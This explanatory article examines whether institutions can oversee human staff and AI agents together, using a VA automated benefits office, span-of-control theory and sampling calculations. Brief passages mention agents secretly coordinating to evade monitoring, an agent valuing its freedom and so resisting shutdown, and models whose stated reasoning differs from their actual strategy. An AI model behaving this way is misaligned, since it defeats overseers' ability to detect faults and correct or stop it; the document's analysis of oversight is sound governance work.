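# Whether institutions can oversee humans and AI systems simultaneously

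## What it means to oversee people and AI systems together

Parallel oversight means that one institution, or several linked ones, supervises both the people and the machines engaged in an activity. Most countries set up these two kinds of supervision separately. For example, a medical board disciplines doctors, while a different agency approves the scanners those doctors use. AI systems have made this separation harder to maintain because they now answer customers, write software, process benefit claims and drive taxis, often beside people who do the same work. Whoever is responsible for that work may have to watch and correct both. Almost nobody has directly tested whether institutions can do this.

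### A claims office in Philadelphia

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans whose deaths resulted from their military service. Since May 2020, software has processed these claims first. It extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and application form, then applies rules written by VA staff. If a claim satisfies every rule, the software grants the benefit, authorises the payment and produces the letter without requiring anyone to handle the file. All other claims go to staff at a processing centre in Philadelphia, where some gather evidence and others decide the claims. The same statute and procedures manual govern both routes.

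A supervisor in charge of both people and AI systems would have two quite different jobs. If a human processor keeps leaving things out of decision letters, the supervisor can read a sample of the letters, explain the rule and, if that fails, start disciplinary proceedings. These steps don't help with software, where somebody has to find the faulty rule, log it as a defect and get the technical department to rewrite it. An outside overseer has to establish whether human and automated processing both meet the statute, and whether the office's own checks would have caught a failure in either.

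The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) is an example of that outside work. Inspectors examined 160 of the estimated 8,100 claims that the software granted between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural deficiency, typically an incomplete list of the evidence or no statement of the findings in the survivor's favour. At least 2 percent involved improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. WFDD (2026), a regional public radio station, described one claim that the software granted even though the veteran's service-connected condition was hypertension and the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition.

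The office checked its software with a separate quality checklist. Reviewers asked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. For staff decisions, they also asked whether the file contained a complete summary of the evidence and whether the processor had developed the claim properly. So the office applied more of the law to its staff than to its software. An analyst reported the missing evidence lists in April 2020, and the office closed the report that month without changing anything.

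VA managers objected to any suggestion that the two checklists should be identical, and the inspectors replied that they wanted equal scrutiny, not identical checklists. The inspectors' position is stronger, because software can misread the same field in thousands of scans and a tired clerk can skip a page, so sensible checks will differ even where the legal standard is the same. A more serious limit is that the inspectors sampled only automated claims, so their review can't show whether staff did better. Staff probably did no better at writing explanations, since managers told the inspectors that processors often wrote short ones where the manual required long ones. VA then dropped that requirement for everyone.

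The Philadelphia software follows fixed rules and can only issue approvals. An AI agent in its place would be harder to supervise. According to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, Brian Peltier, who heads AI at the US Social Security Administration, said in June 2026 that agents were ready for his agency's work. He also called them "nondeterministic", meaning they may act unexpectedly. He said agencies must test them from the beginning and keep sampling their output once they are in use.

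### Terms

Oversight means that a person or body watches what someone or something does, judges it against a standard, and can correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight of AI as deliberate monitoring with the power to intervene, and measures its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. The paper also divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, a designer watches many outputs for signs that the system is getting worse, and retrains it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The Philadelphia office had no real-time oversight of automated grants, and its systemic oversight left out much of the law. The inspectors provided something like compliance oversight, but long after the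 letters had gone out.

An institution here means any organisation or community with standing rules and some power to enforce them, including regulators, public agencies, firms and Wikipedia's volunteer editors. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools, rather than giving a single answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes how this works. A language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step and returns the result, and the loop repeats.

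The developer builds a system and the deployer puts it to use. In Philadelphia one department did both, so staff who found a fault could in principle have their colleagues repair it. An agency that buys its agent from a vendor may not have that kind of access to the developers.

### Who oversees whom

An office that uses both people and AI systems has four relations of oversight. The institution oversees its people, as when a reviewer reads a processor's decisions, and it oversees its AI systems, as with the checklist for automated grants. People also oversee AI systems. A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can stop, a machine's individual actions, and VA describes its handling of disability claims in roughly these terms. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* quotes a VA official who told a House subcommittee that a trained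 employee decides every claim.

AI systems also oversee people, though usually in small ways so far. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent that took part in a team's shared workspace. The agent tagged people in tasks and, according to the paper, exercised some evaluative judgement and even social control over its human colleagues. The paper concludes that organisations cannot simply retrofit structures designed for people alone.

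Much of the difficulty arises because these relations overlap. If a caseworker approves an agent's draft, the institution has to judge the caseworker's checking as well as the draft. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of workplace agents, found that the most frequent and most severe risks in its dataset clustered where people interpret agents' output and act on it. An audit of the model would miss those risks, and an ordinary staff appraisal probably would too. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore proposes studying the whole human-agent workflow. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), a whitepaper from a workshop of academics, firms and regulators, surveys existing governance frameworks and finds little guidance on how to evaluate such a workflow, including the unrecorded hours people spend verifying machine output.

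### Two inherited models

Institutions train, license, employ and discipline people, and anyone those people injure can sue. This arrangement depends on a person staying the same person from year to year and caring about losing money, a job or a reputation. It works well even when duties are vague. For example, nobody writes down in advance everything a caseworker might do.

Institutions oversee machines differently from people. Engineers test them, regulators certify the design, manufacturers recall faulty batches, and insurers cover the remaining risk. These methods depend on someone being able to say in advance what the machine will do, and on each unit behaving like the one that passed the test.

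AI agents fit the second model badly because they can do so many different things. Reid and colleagues describe risk assessors who must sign off a system whose possible activities nobody can list. Many assessors decline, and the project stays an experiment. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until it resembles an ordinary machine, which also removes much of the reason for having one. Reid and colleagues raise the alternative of treating the agent as an apprentice and trusting it more as evidence of good work builds up. But they add that an AI "is not sanctionable", so it would not be accountable in the same way as an apprentice.

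*Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers whether a developer could make an AI agent respond to sanctions and finds the idea hazardous. Agents do not by default value money, liberty or reputation, so it is unclear how fines, prison or disgrace would deter them. If a developer built in such motives, an agent that valued its own funds would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Making agents responsive to sanctions is not worth that risk, because switching them off is the one correction that the machine model reliably provides.

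*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues the opposite: rules that only trace each agent to a responsible human will solve a small share of the problems, and the law will eventually need to give agents themselves incentives. This argument depends on agents having their own goals and pursuing them in ways their human principals cannot predict. The less likely that seems, the more problems ordinary liability for developers and deployers can address. Both approaches require a way to tell agents apart. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who study the legal infrastructure for agents, that the registration systems for this do not yet exist.

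### How the overseen parties differ

The speed and volume of agents' work strain every arrangement that relies on someone reading it. Agents act faster than their supervisors can follow, so supervisors sooner reach the limits on how many subordinates one person can direct and how much a sample can reveal. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation. Reviewers begin to accept output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong (automation bias), or approve requests by reflex, and this can continue for a long time before anything visibly fails. Interviews in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) suggest that separate governance teams that act only when an event triggers a review already struggle with the effort of communicating with operational staff. Agents increase the number of these events. The study recommends moving much of the oversight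 into the departments that use the agents, with central coordination. This is sensible, but caseworkers would have to do the extra work.

Agents also come in identical copies. A processor who misunderstands a rule makes errors in one caseload, whereas the omissions in the Philadelphia letters affected nearly all of the 8,100 grants, a pattern engineers call correlated failure. Because the fault was so uniform, however, the inspectors needed only 20 more files in late 2025 to confirm that similar errors persisted, and one rewritten rule could correct every later letter, which no training course can do for a workforce. It is unclear how much of this advantage remains when an agent's output varies from run to run.

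An AI agent's identity need not persist the way a person's does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the term "identity friction" for the difficulty a person has in becoming someone else. An agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company reopen under another name. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A single organisation can address the problem fairly simply by giving each agent an identifier and a named owner and barring agents from using staff logins, but nobody has the authority to impose these rules on the open internet.

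An office that relies on both people and AI may punish employees for the software's errors, because punishment deters only people. At a House hearing covered by FedScoop, Representative Nikki Budzinski complained that the VA punishes employees who miss production targets while giving them tools that often produce incorrect information. She was speaking as a critic of the department and gave no figures on how often this happens.

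An AI agent's operator can log every input, tool call and intermediate step, which gives a more complete record than any employee leaves. But Reid and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on. When several agents share a task, no single log holds the whole chain. A system also keeps complete records only if it is designed to. The Philadelphia software, for example, checked whether a claimant was really the surviving spouse, but its decisions often did not list the evidence on that question.

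Finally, people have rights against their overseers. An institution can read an agent's entire log, replay its decisions and suspend it on suspicion. Treating a caseworker that way would breach privacy or employment law in many countries, and staff facing dismissal can often demand a hearing. Records of people and records of agents are hard to keep apart in a shared workspace. In the study of the agent teammate, the agent raised worries about active surveillance, although it gathered data in functionally the same way as the email and chat systems people already used. The public also has rights, which apply regardless of who or what makes the decision. US law entitles a survivor to the same reasoned notice whether a clerk or a program handled the claim.

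### What carries over from managing people

Reid and colleagues argue that much of how organisations oversee people also applies to AI systems. Organisations have always had to coordinate imperfect workers, and three of their practices extend to agents with little change: giving each role the fewest permissions it needs, separating duties so that nobody can both start and approve a consequential action, and keeping an audit trail. The Philadelphia office separates duties among its staff but not for its software. A representative who implements a decision may not also authorise it, whereas the software prepares the decision, authorises the payment and writes the letter.

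A second agent could nominally restore the separation. But if both agents ran on the same model, they might miss the same errors. The Gradient Institute report raises this danger for language models that grade other models' work. Two clerks can also miss the same error, but they are less likely to do so for the same reason every time.

Other habits from overseeing people do not carry over to AI agents. Escalating problems at human pace fails when an error can spread through a system before anyone intervenes, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter an agent. Reid and colleagues instead want automatic guardrails and an identifiable party who is accountable for each agent, the process it runs and the limits on it.

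Their report is a framework drawn from the research literature and consultations with industry. It offers a set of controls but does not measure how well they work. It concentrates on agents dealing with other agents, and leaves to future work the hybrid workforce, in which people and agents work as peers and delegate to each other. Its guidance therefore largely does not cover a mixed claims office. The report also treats as an open question whether managing agents like human workers is the best approach at all.

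### Four tests, and the evidence for them

An institution that oversees people and AI systems together needs enough staff, money, tools and authority to cover both. Some officials already think institutions lack this capacity. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that view from Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who would give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously instead of keeping a human in the loop. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep people in the loop.

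An overseer meets the test of information if it can see what each party did and establish which person, system or organisation caused an outcome (attribution). Congress lacked basic facts about the death claims. A 2022 law required VA to explain how it would honour the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end", but VA did not disclose in its plan that some grants were automated end-to-end.

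The test for cognitive load is whether an individual overseer can stay attentive and judge independently while switching between human and machine work. The test for accountability is whether an identifiable party answers for the result and has the power to correct it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, which creates an illusion of control. An institution can pass one test and fail another. In April 2020, for example, the Philadelphia office had the information it needed in its analyst's report but did not act.

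The evidence on all four is indirect. Theory can set limits on what a team of a given size can check, if its assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate why a supervisor misses an error, usually in short tasks with little at stake. Aviation and finance have long records of regulating people and machines together, but most of those machines did far narrower work than today's agents. Workplaces that already mix people and agents show what happens in practice, generally without a comparison group. Inquiries into failures explain how things went wrong, but not how often they do. Surveys record what overseers believe about their own resources. Nearly all of this evidence also has to be applied to settings other than the one it came from. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports that most network research has examined groups of only people or only AI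 systems, and that how far its findings apply to mixed groups remains open.

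## Theory: how much an overseer can check

### Enough ways to respond

A supervisor who responds to every problem in the same way will handle some problems badly, even with a large staff. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) developed this observation into the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of distinct states something can take. A regulator, meaning anything used to keep a system near a goal, can hold outcomes steady only if it has enough distinct responses for the distinct disturbances that reach it. If it responds to two different disturbances in the same way, it gets two different results, and at least one misses the goal.

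Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses. K is buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without a response. The subtraction works if the varieties are logarithms. With 32 kinds of disturbance, four responses and no buffering, at least 32/4 = 8 kinds of outcome remain, or 5 − 2 = 3 in base-2 logarithms.

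People often quote a stronger version, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it leaves out K, the buffering term. A bacterium has only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI agent might do, so under the stronger version no office could control one. Under the weaker version, an office can add buffering, such as a delay before money leaves the account, or reduce the disturbances by narrowing the agent's permissions.

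An office that employs both caseworkers and AI agents needs a set of responses for each, and it has to know which response fits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a second reading of the law, in which the available information limits how well a regulator can choose. The law offers little more practical guidance than this. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, objects that applying it to human institutions is more art than science. The objection has merit, because nobody knows how to count the disturbances in a benefits office.

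### How many subordinates one person can direct

In management writing, the span of control is the number of subordinates one supervisor can direct effectively. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted the best-known attempt to calculate it, by the consultant V. A. Graicunas. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, Graicunas counts six relationships for Tom to consider: two between Tom and his subordinates, two for how each subordinate behaves when the other is present, and two for what each thinks of the other.

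For n subordinates there are n direct relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships, which are the views the subordinates hold of one another. Each subordinate also belongs to 2^(n−1) − 1 groups of two or more, which adds n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. The total is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1). Four subordinates give 44 relationships, five give 100 and six give 222.

Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates and most probably only four. He assumed this limit rather than deriving it from the formula. He took 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships as the most one supervisor can watch, and these are exactly the numbers that four subordinates generate. To support a small limit, he cited military custom and the observation that most people can repeat only about six digits from memory. His chapter also includes a lower count, which treats each pair and each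 group as one relationship and gives 41 relationships for five subordinates and 78 for six.

The more basic objection is that the formula counts possible relationships, not actual ones. If a supervisor's four caseworkers each receive an AI agent to draft files, counting the agents as subordinates raises the total from 44 relationships to 1,080. But if each agent works only with its own caseworker, the supervisor has eight individuals to direct and four pairs whose cooperation matters, for a total of 12 relationships.

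Graicunas accepted part of this objection. He exempted routine work in which subordinates have little contact with one another, and mentioned a British general who managed six subordinates because three of them commanded similar brigades that did not regularly deal with each other. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) likewise excludes repetitive work that managers control through individual output figures. Fifty copies of an agent working through separate claims fit this exemption well, but would fit it badly if they passed work to each other.

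A narrow span also has a drawback. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, pointed out that it adds layers, so a matter between two people in different branches must go up to a common superior and back down. He wrote two equally plausible reports on one small health department. The first recommended adding a chief inspector and a head nurse to relieve a health officer with eleven direct subordinates, and the second recommended abolishing those same posts to cut red tape. Simon complained that advocates of three, five or eleven subordinates never explained their choice. This is slightly unfair to Graicunas, who offered a calculation in a volume that Simon cites, but that calculation depends on the unexplained figures 12 and 28.

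Span of control has since almost disappeared from academic work, according to the political scientist Kenneth Meier, although managers still have to decide who reports to whom. So there is no established number of people one manager can oversee that could serve as a baseline for adding AI agents to a team. The comparable quantity for machines is fan-out, the number one person can supervise at once. It depends on the person's attention and fatigue, which only experiments can measure.

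### Sending up only the exceptions

A supervisor can direct far more workers if they bring only the problems they cannot solve. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) sets out a theory of hierarchy based on this idea. Matching a problem with someone who knows the answer takes time and effort, so it is efficient for front-line workers to learn to solve the common, easy problems and for a few specialists to learn to solve the rare, hard ones. A worker tries each problem first and passes it up only after failing.

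The number of workers a specialist can serve depends on how often they ask questions and how long each answer takes. A specialist who can answer 40 questions a day can serve 40 workers who each ask one a day, or 400 who each ask one every ten days. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that the early empirical research has confirmed many of the theory's main implications. That research concerned firms and economies, and applying the theory to mixed teams of people and AI agents is new.

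If an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and refers 5 percent of them, it produces 100 questions, two and a half times the 40 that the specialist can answer. To stay within that limit, it can refer only 2 percent. An office that adds copies of the agent without adding specialists has to lower the percentage each time. It may do so because the agent has become more competent or only because the queue is too long, and the referral figures look the same in both cases.

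The theory also assumes that workers know when a problem is beyond them. People are unreliable judges of this, and Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers and often misstate their confidence. Workers can't escalate a problem they don't recognise. In Philadelphia, the claim that the software granted on the basis of the wrong kind of hypertension did not go to a specialist, because the software had classed it as satisfying the rules. An overseer who sees only exceptions therefore needs another way to find mistakes among the cases that looked ordinary.

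### Patrols and alarms

The overseer can look for those mistakes or wait for someone to complain about them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named these methods police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight, terms political scientists still use. In the first, the US Congress examines a sample of federal agencies' actions on its own initiative. In the second, it sets up rules and procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and it acts when they do.

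Alarms are less work for Congress because other people gather the information. They also help when a statute is vague. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of study notes on the article, explains that a complaint identifies who has a grievance and against which agency, while a patrol may not reveal a violation at all. McCubbins and Schwartz inferred that a Congress that rarely patrols may be acting rationally rather than neglecting its duty. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds a less flattering explanation: patrols take time and win members few votes, whereas alarms win headlines. Scholars still disagreed about whether either kind of oversight is enough. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described one group who equated delegation to expert officials with abdication and another who thought that oversight could restrain those officials.

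How well alarms work depends heavily on who raises them. Cameron and Gordon's *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021) reviews the later theory. Officials who expect a complaint may behave better beforehand. But clients complain when an agency refuses a benefit and keep quiet when it grants one by mistake. A monitor with extreme views may complain so often that its superior stops listening. In their own analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's accusations against an incumbent can inform voters well, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort.

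Satisfied clients don't complain, which is a serious problem for overseeing an office like the one in Philadelphia. Its software could only grant claims, so a survivor who received an improper payment had no reason to report it, and a patrol by inspectors was more likely to uncover it than a complaint. Software that refuses claims should be easier to oversee through complaints. While similar complaints about different clerks may have separate causes, those about copies of one program probably share a cause, and the operator can read the logs to check whether they do.

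### What happens to the work nobody measures

Checking also changes how people work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks, or one task with several aspects. The worker has limited attention to divide among them. If the employer pays for results in one task, the worker shifts attention to it from the others. Piece rates can therefore raise output but lower its quality. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly feared that teachers would drill basic skills more and give less attention to curiosity and writing.

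In the model, the employer and worker jointly try to maximise B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα. The vector t lists the effort given to each task, B is the benefit of that effort and C is its cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of tying pay to imperfect measurements, where α lists the rate of pay for each measured result, Σ describes the measurement error and r is the worker's aversion to risk. The worker chooses t in response to α and ignores B. When C depends only on total effort, raising one rate of pay draws effort away from the other tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder a competing task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for the task the employer can measure. A fixed wage with no performance pay can be the best contract.

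Their other remedy is to redesign jobs. The employer should make one worker responsible for each task, and put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The worker with the easily measured tasks can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything that matters.

The model applies to caseworkers who both decide claims and check an agent's drafts. Their managers can easily count completed claims but find it much harder to tell a careful check from a quick glance, so a caseworker with a production target will save time on the checking. The model implies that the office should separate the two jobs or drop the target. The same problem arises for reviewers, because a quota of 40 files a day rewards them for opening files, whether or not they find anything.

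Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not describe an AI agent directly, because an agent has no wage to maximise. It may describe the people who build agents. Reid and colleagues report that developers have improved agents partly by training them on tasks whose results a program can verify. Agents work best in software engineering, where errors show up quickly, and struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the answer. The causes differ from those in the model, but an overseer should also expect agents to be weakest in the part of the work that is hardest to measure.

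### An invented office

A hypothetical office employs 100 caseworkers, who each make 20 decisions a day, or 2,000 in total. It also runs 50 copies of one AI agent, which each make 2,000 decisions a day, or 100,000 in total. Ten reviewers each check 40 decisions a day, or 400 in total. If they spread these checks evenly over all 102,000 decisions, they check 0.39 percent of them.

Suppose a caseworker saves effort worth 100 by cutting a corner, and loses 20,000 if a reviewer finds out. A caseworker who cares only about these amounts will follow the rules if the chance of getting caught is above 0.5 percent, because the expected penalty is then more than 100. The even spread of reviews gives an expected penalty of about 78, so the caseworker gains on average by cutting the corner.

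Before the agents arrived, the same ten reviewers could check 400 of 2,000 decisions, or 20 percent, and the expected penalty was 4,000. The caseworkers have not changed since then, but the office no longer deters them because it kept one sampling rule for everybody while the volume of decisions grew fifty-fold.

Fixing this takes few extra checks. An even spread gives the caseworkers about eight checks a day between them. If the reviewers reserve 20 a day for them, the chance of detection rises to 1 percent and the expected penalty to 200. Eleven checks would be just enough, so 20 leaves some margin. With 20, each caseworker is checked about once every five working days, without knowing which decision the reviewer will pick.

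The reviewers use the other 380 checks on the agent, looking for a fault that someone can repair. If a fault affects a share p of decisions at random, the chance that n checks include at least one bad decision is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault in one decision out of 100, the reviewers need 299 checks for a 95 percent chance, which they complete within a day. For a fault in one decision out of 10,000, they need nearly 30,000 checks, or about 79 days. The copies make ten bad decisions a day at that rate, so they will have made about 790 by then.

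The rarer fault takes about 100 times as long to find, but it causes no more bad decisions before it is found. The common fault causes 1,000 bad decisions a day. If the reviewers work at an even pace, about 790 of these have passed by the 299th check, when the reviewers have a 95 percent chance of having found the fault. For any random fault this uncommon, the number of bad decisions by that point is roughly three divided by the share of decisions that reviewers check, which is 0.38 percent here. If the office doubles the number of copies and keeps its 380 checks, the number of bad decisions also doubles, to nearly 1,600. The office can reduce it only by checking a larger share or by finding faults in some other way.

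This method is impractical for the caseworkers' files. A check on one caseworker reveals little about the next, so to look for a fault in 1 percent of each person's files, an overseer would need 299 checks per person, or 29,900 for 100 caseworkers. At 20 checks a day, that would take nearly 1,500 days, and each faulty caseworker would still have a 5 percent chance of escaping notice.

People and copies therefore need different checking methods. For people, the office should check a small, unpredictable sample of everyone's work and attach consequences to the results. This deters deliberate shortcuts but does little about honest mistakes, so the office still needs training and colleagues who ask questions. For copies, the office should pool its checks, because each check is evidence about all 50. It can also test the agent before release on old cases with known correct answers, and a program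 can do much of the marking.

Complaints can reveal an error sooner than either kind of sample if the people affected notice it. Suppose the 1-in-10,000 fault wrongly refuses benefits and one victim in ten complains. The office then receives about one complaint a day, and has a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one within 29 bad decisions, or about three days. If the fault wrongly grants benefits, probably nobody complains, and the office again has to wait 79 days.

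### Where the example breaks

Reviewers miss some faults, and they miss more when they are tired. If they spot only half the faults they look at, the caseworkers' chance of getting caught falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the point at which deterrence stops working. The rare software fault then takes about 158 days to find and lets through about 1,580 bad decisions. More checks can make up for these misses. But if a fault looks right to every reviewer, the chance of detection is zero no matter how many checks they make.

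False alarms also cause trouble. If reviewers wrongly object to 1 percent of sound decisions, they will raise almost four false alarms a day about the agent, while the 1-in-10,000 fault will appear in their sample about once every 26 days. The engineers will then receive about 100 false reports for each real one, and may well stop reading them before the real one arrives. Reviewers with no bias can therefore cause the same problem as a monitor who complains too often.

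The example depends mostly on the assumption that copies behave alike. Reid and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt. The method still works if runs vary randomly, provided every copy has the same error rate, but it fails if the copies differ in lasting ways. If each of the 50 copies has its own instructions, memory or tools, a fault may exist in only one of them, and the reviewers have to check each copy separately. For a 1 percent fault, that means 14,950 checks, which take 39 days instead of one.

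Updates shorten the time reviewers have to check each version. If the developer replaces the model every 30 days, the reviewers complete 11,400 checks on each version, which gives them only a 68 percent chance of finding the 1-in-10,000 fault before their evidence goes out of date. An office can keep its evidence valid for longer by freezing versions and refusing to let teams customise their copies. These measures make the system somewhat less useful, but without them the office has to check 50 fast workers separately instead of one system.

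People are less independent than the example assumes. Caseworkers who learned a rule from the same bad memo make the same mistake, and then 299 checks across the whole group would find a 1 percent fault, as with software. In Philadelphia, many staff seem to have had the habit of writing short explanations. Caseworkers who rely on the same agent's drafts will also share its errors. A reviewer in such an office should sort decisions by what produced them, including which version of the agent wrote the draft, because the signer's job title may no longer indicate where the error came from.

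Faults are seldom random either, which can make them easier or harder to find. If the 1-in-10,000 fault consists of mishandling every claim with one rare diagnosis, an office that sorts claims into 1,000 diagnoses and checks one of each will find it in under three days. But the office has to sort by the right feature, and nobody knows in advance which one that is. Deliberate evasion makes faults harder to find. Caseworkers learn which files reviewers tend to open, and Reid and colleagues' list of failures that worry safety researchers includes agents that secretly coordinate to evade monitoring. If bad decisions are kept out of the sample, a clean result means very little. Some checks should therefore stay random even when the office thinks it knows where to look.

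The agent's deployer in this example also has no financial reason to prevent faults. Suppose a contractor runs the agent and saves 1 per decision, or 100,000 a day, by leaving out a safeguard, and that this causes the 1 percent fault. The 380 checks find an average of 3.8 bad decisions on the first day. At a penalty of 20,000 each, the contractor can expect to pay 76,000, which is less than it saves, even though the reviewers make no mistakes.

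Charging for the estimated total would reverse the result, because a penalty on all of the day's wrong decisions, about 1,000, would be 20 million. A regulator can defend such an estimate more easily for copies than for people, since a sample of one system's output is evidence about the rest of its output, while a sample of one clerk's files is weak evidence about her colleagues' work. The VA inspectors made such an estimate from their sample of automated grants, but they had no contractor to charge. A fine on a public agency mostly transfers money within government, and it affects later decisions only if it reaches someone who can change the system.

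## Theory: who answers when people and AI systems act together

A fine changes how an office works only if somebody there has to answer for the fault. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. An agency that publishes its error rates is open, but it isn't accountable in this sense unless a forum can question it about them and act if the answers are bad.

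An AI agent can produce an explanation, and a court can judge what it did, but penalties do not deter it. A person or an organisation therefore has to answer to the forum in its place. Scholars and regulators disagree about who that should be.

### Why the wrong person often answers

Large organisations had trouble identifying the responsible person long before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Bovens says a forum can respond by holding accountable the organisation itself, its head, every member equally, or each member according to their contribution. The last is the fairest, but it requires the forum to work out who did what.

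AI agents increase the number of people involved in a decision. A developer trains the model, a vendor writes its instructions, an IT department connects it to the records, a manager decides how fast staff must work, and a caseworker signs the decision. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* describes financial firms in which the technology, operations, compliance and risk departments each hold part of the accountability for AI systems and part of the knowledge about them.

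When responsibility is hard to trace, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that a human operator who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators for not noticing that a valve was stuck open. The operators thought it was shut because of an indicator light, which showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

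An organisation can also fail because different people hold it to account in different ways. In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Koppell (2005) distinguishes five meanings of the word: revealing what one did (transparency), facing consequences (liability), doing what one's superiors want (controllability), following the rules (responsibility) and meeting the needs of the people one serves (responsiveness). He studied ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, and argued that it tried to be accountable in conflicting senses and pleased hardly anyone, a problem he called multiple accountabilities disorder. A caseworker who must meet a production target, apply the statute and treat bereaved families well faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and she may also be the person who checks the AI agent.

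### One wrongful refusal

Suppose a widow applies for a survivor's benefit of $1,500 a month. The office's AI agent, which a vendor supplied, misreads the year on her scanned marriage certificate, concludes that the marriage was too short to qualify, and drafts a refusal. A caseworker who approves 300 drafts a day, one every 90 seconds, approves this one too. The widow appeals and wins eight months later, by which time the office owes her $12,000. The same misreading has caused 399 other refusals, and most of those applicants haven't appealed. If each of the 400 applicants lost the same amount, the total is $4.8 million.

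In an office that has made no special arrangements, the appeal body corrects the widow's file, the office pays her arrears, and a supervisor may reprimand the caseworker. Somebody has explained the error, somebody has paid and somebody has suffered a consequence, but the agent still misreads certificates, so very little has changed for the next applicant.

### A named person for every system

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, consider a human check on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to decide in advance who is responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they introduced the technology.

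The Financial Stability Board's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that firms should document which staff are responsible at each stage of a system's life and assign monitoring to people who did not design the system. Machines may do most of the monitoring, but firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has extended the idea to agents in every industry in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA says continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, so organisations should reserve human approval for checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The law firm CMS explains in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* that the framework also advises tying agents to a human user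 or department that authorises their actions. Allowing a department is a weakness, because it leaves unclear which person should answer for the agent. The framework is also voluntary, although Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

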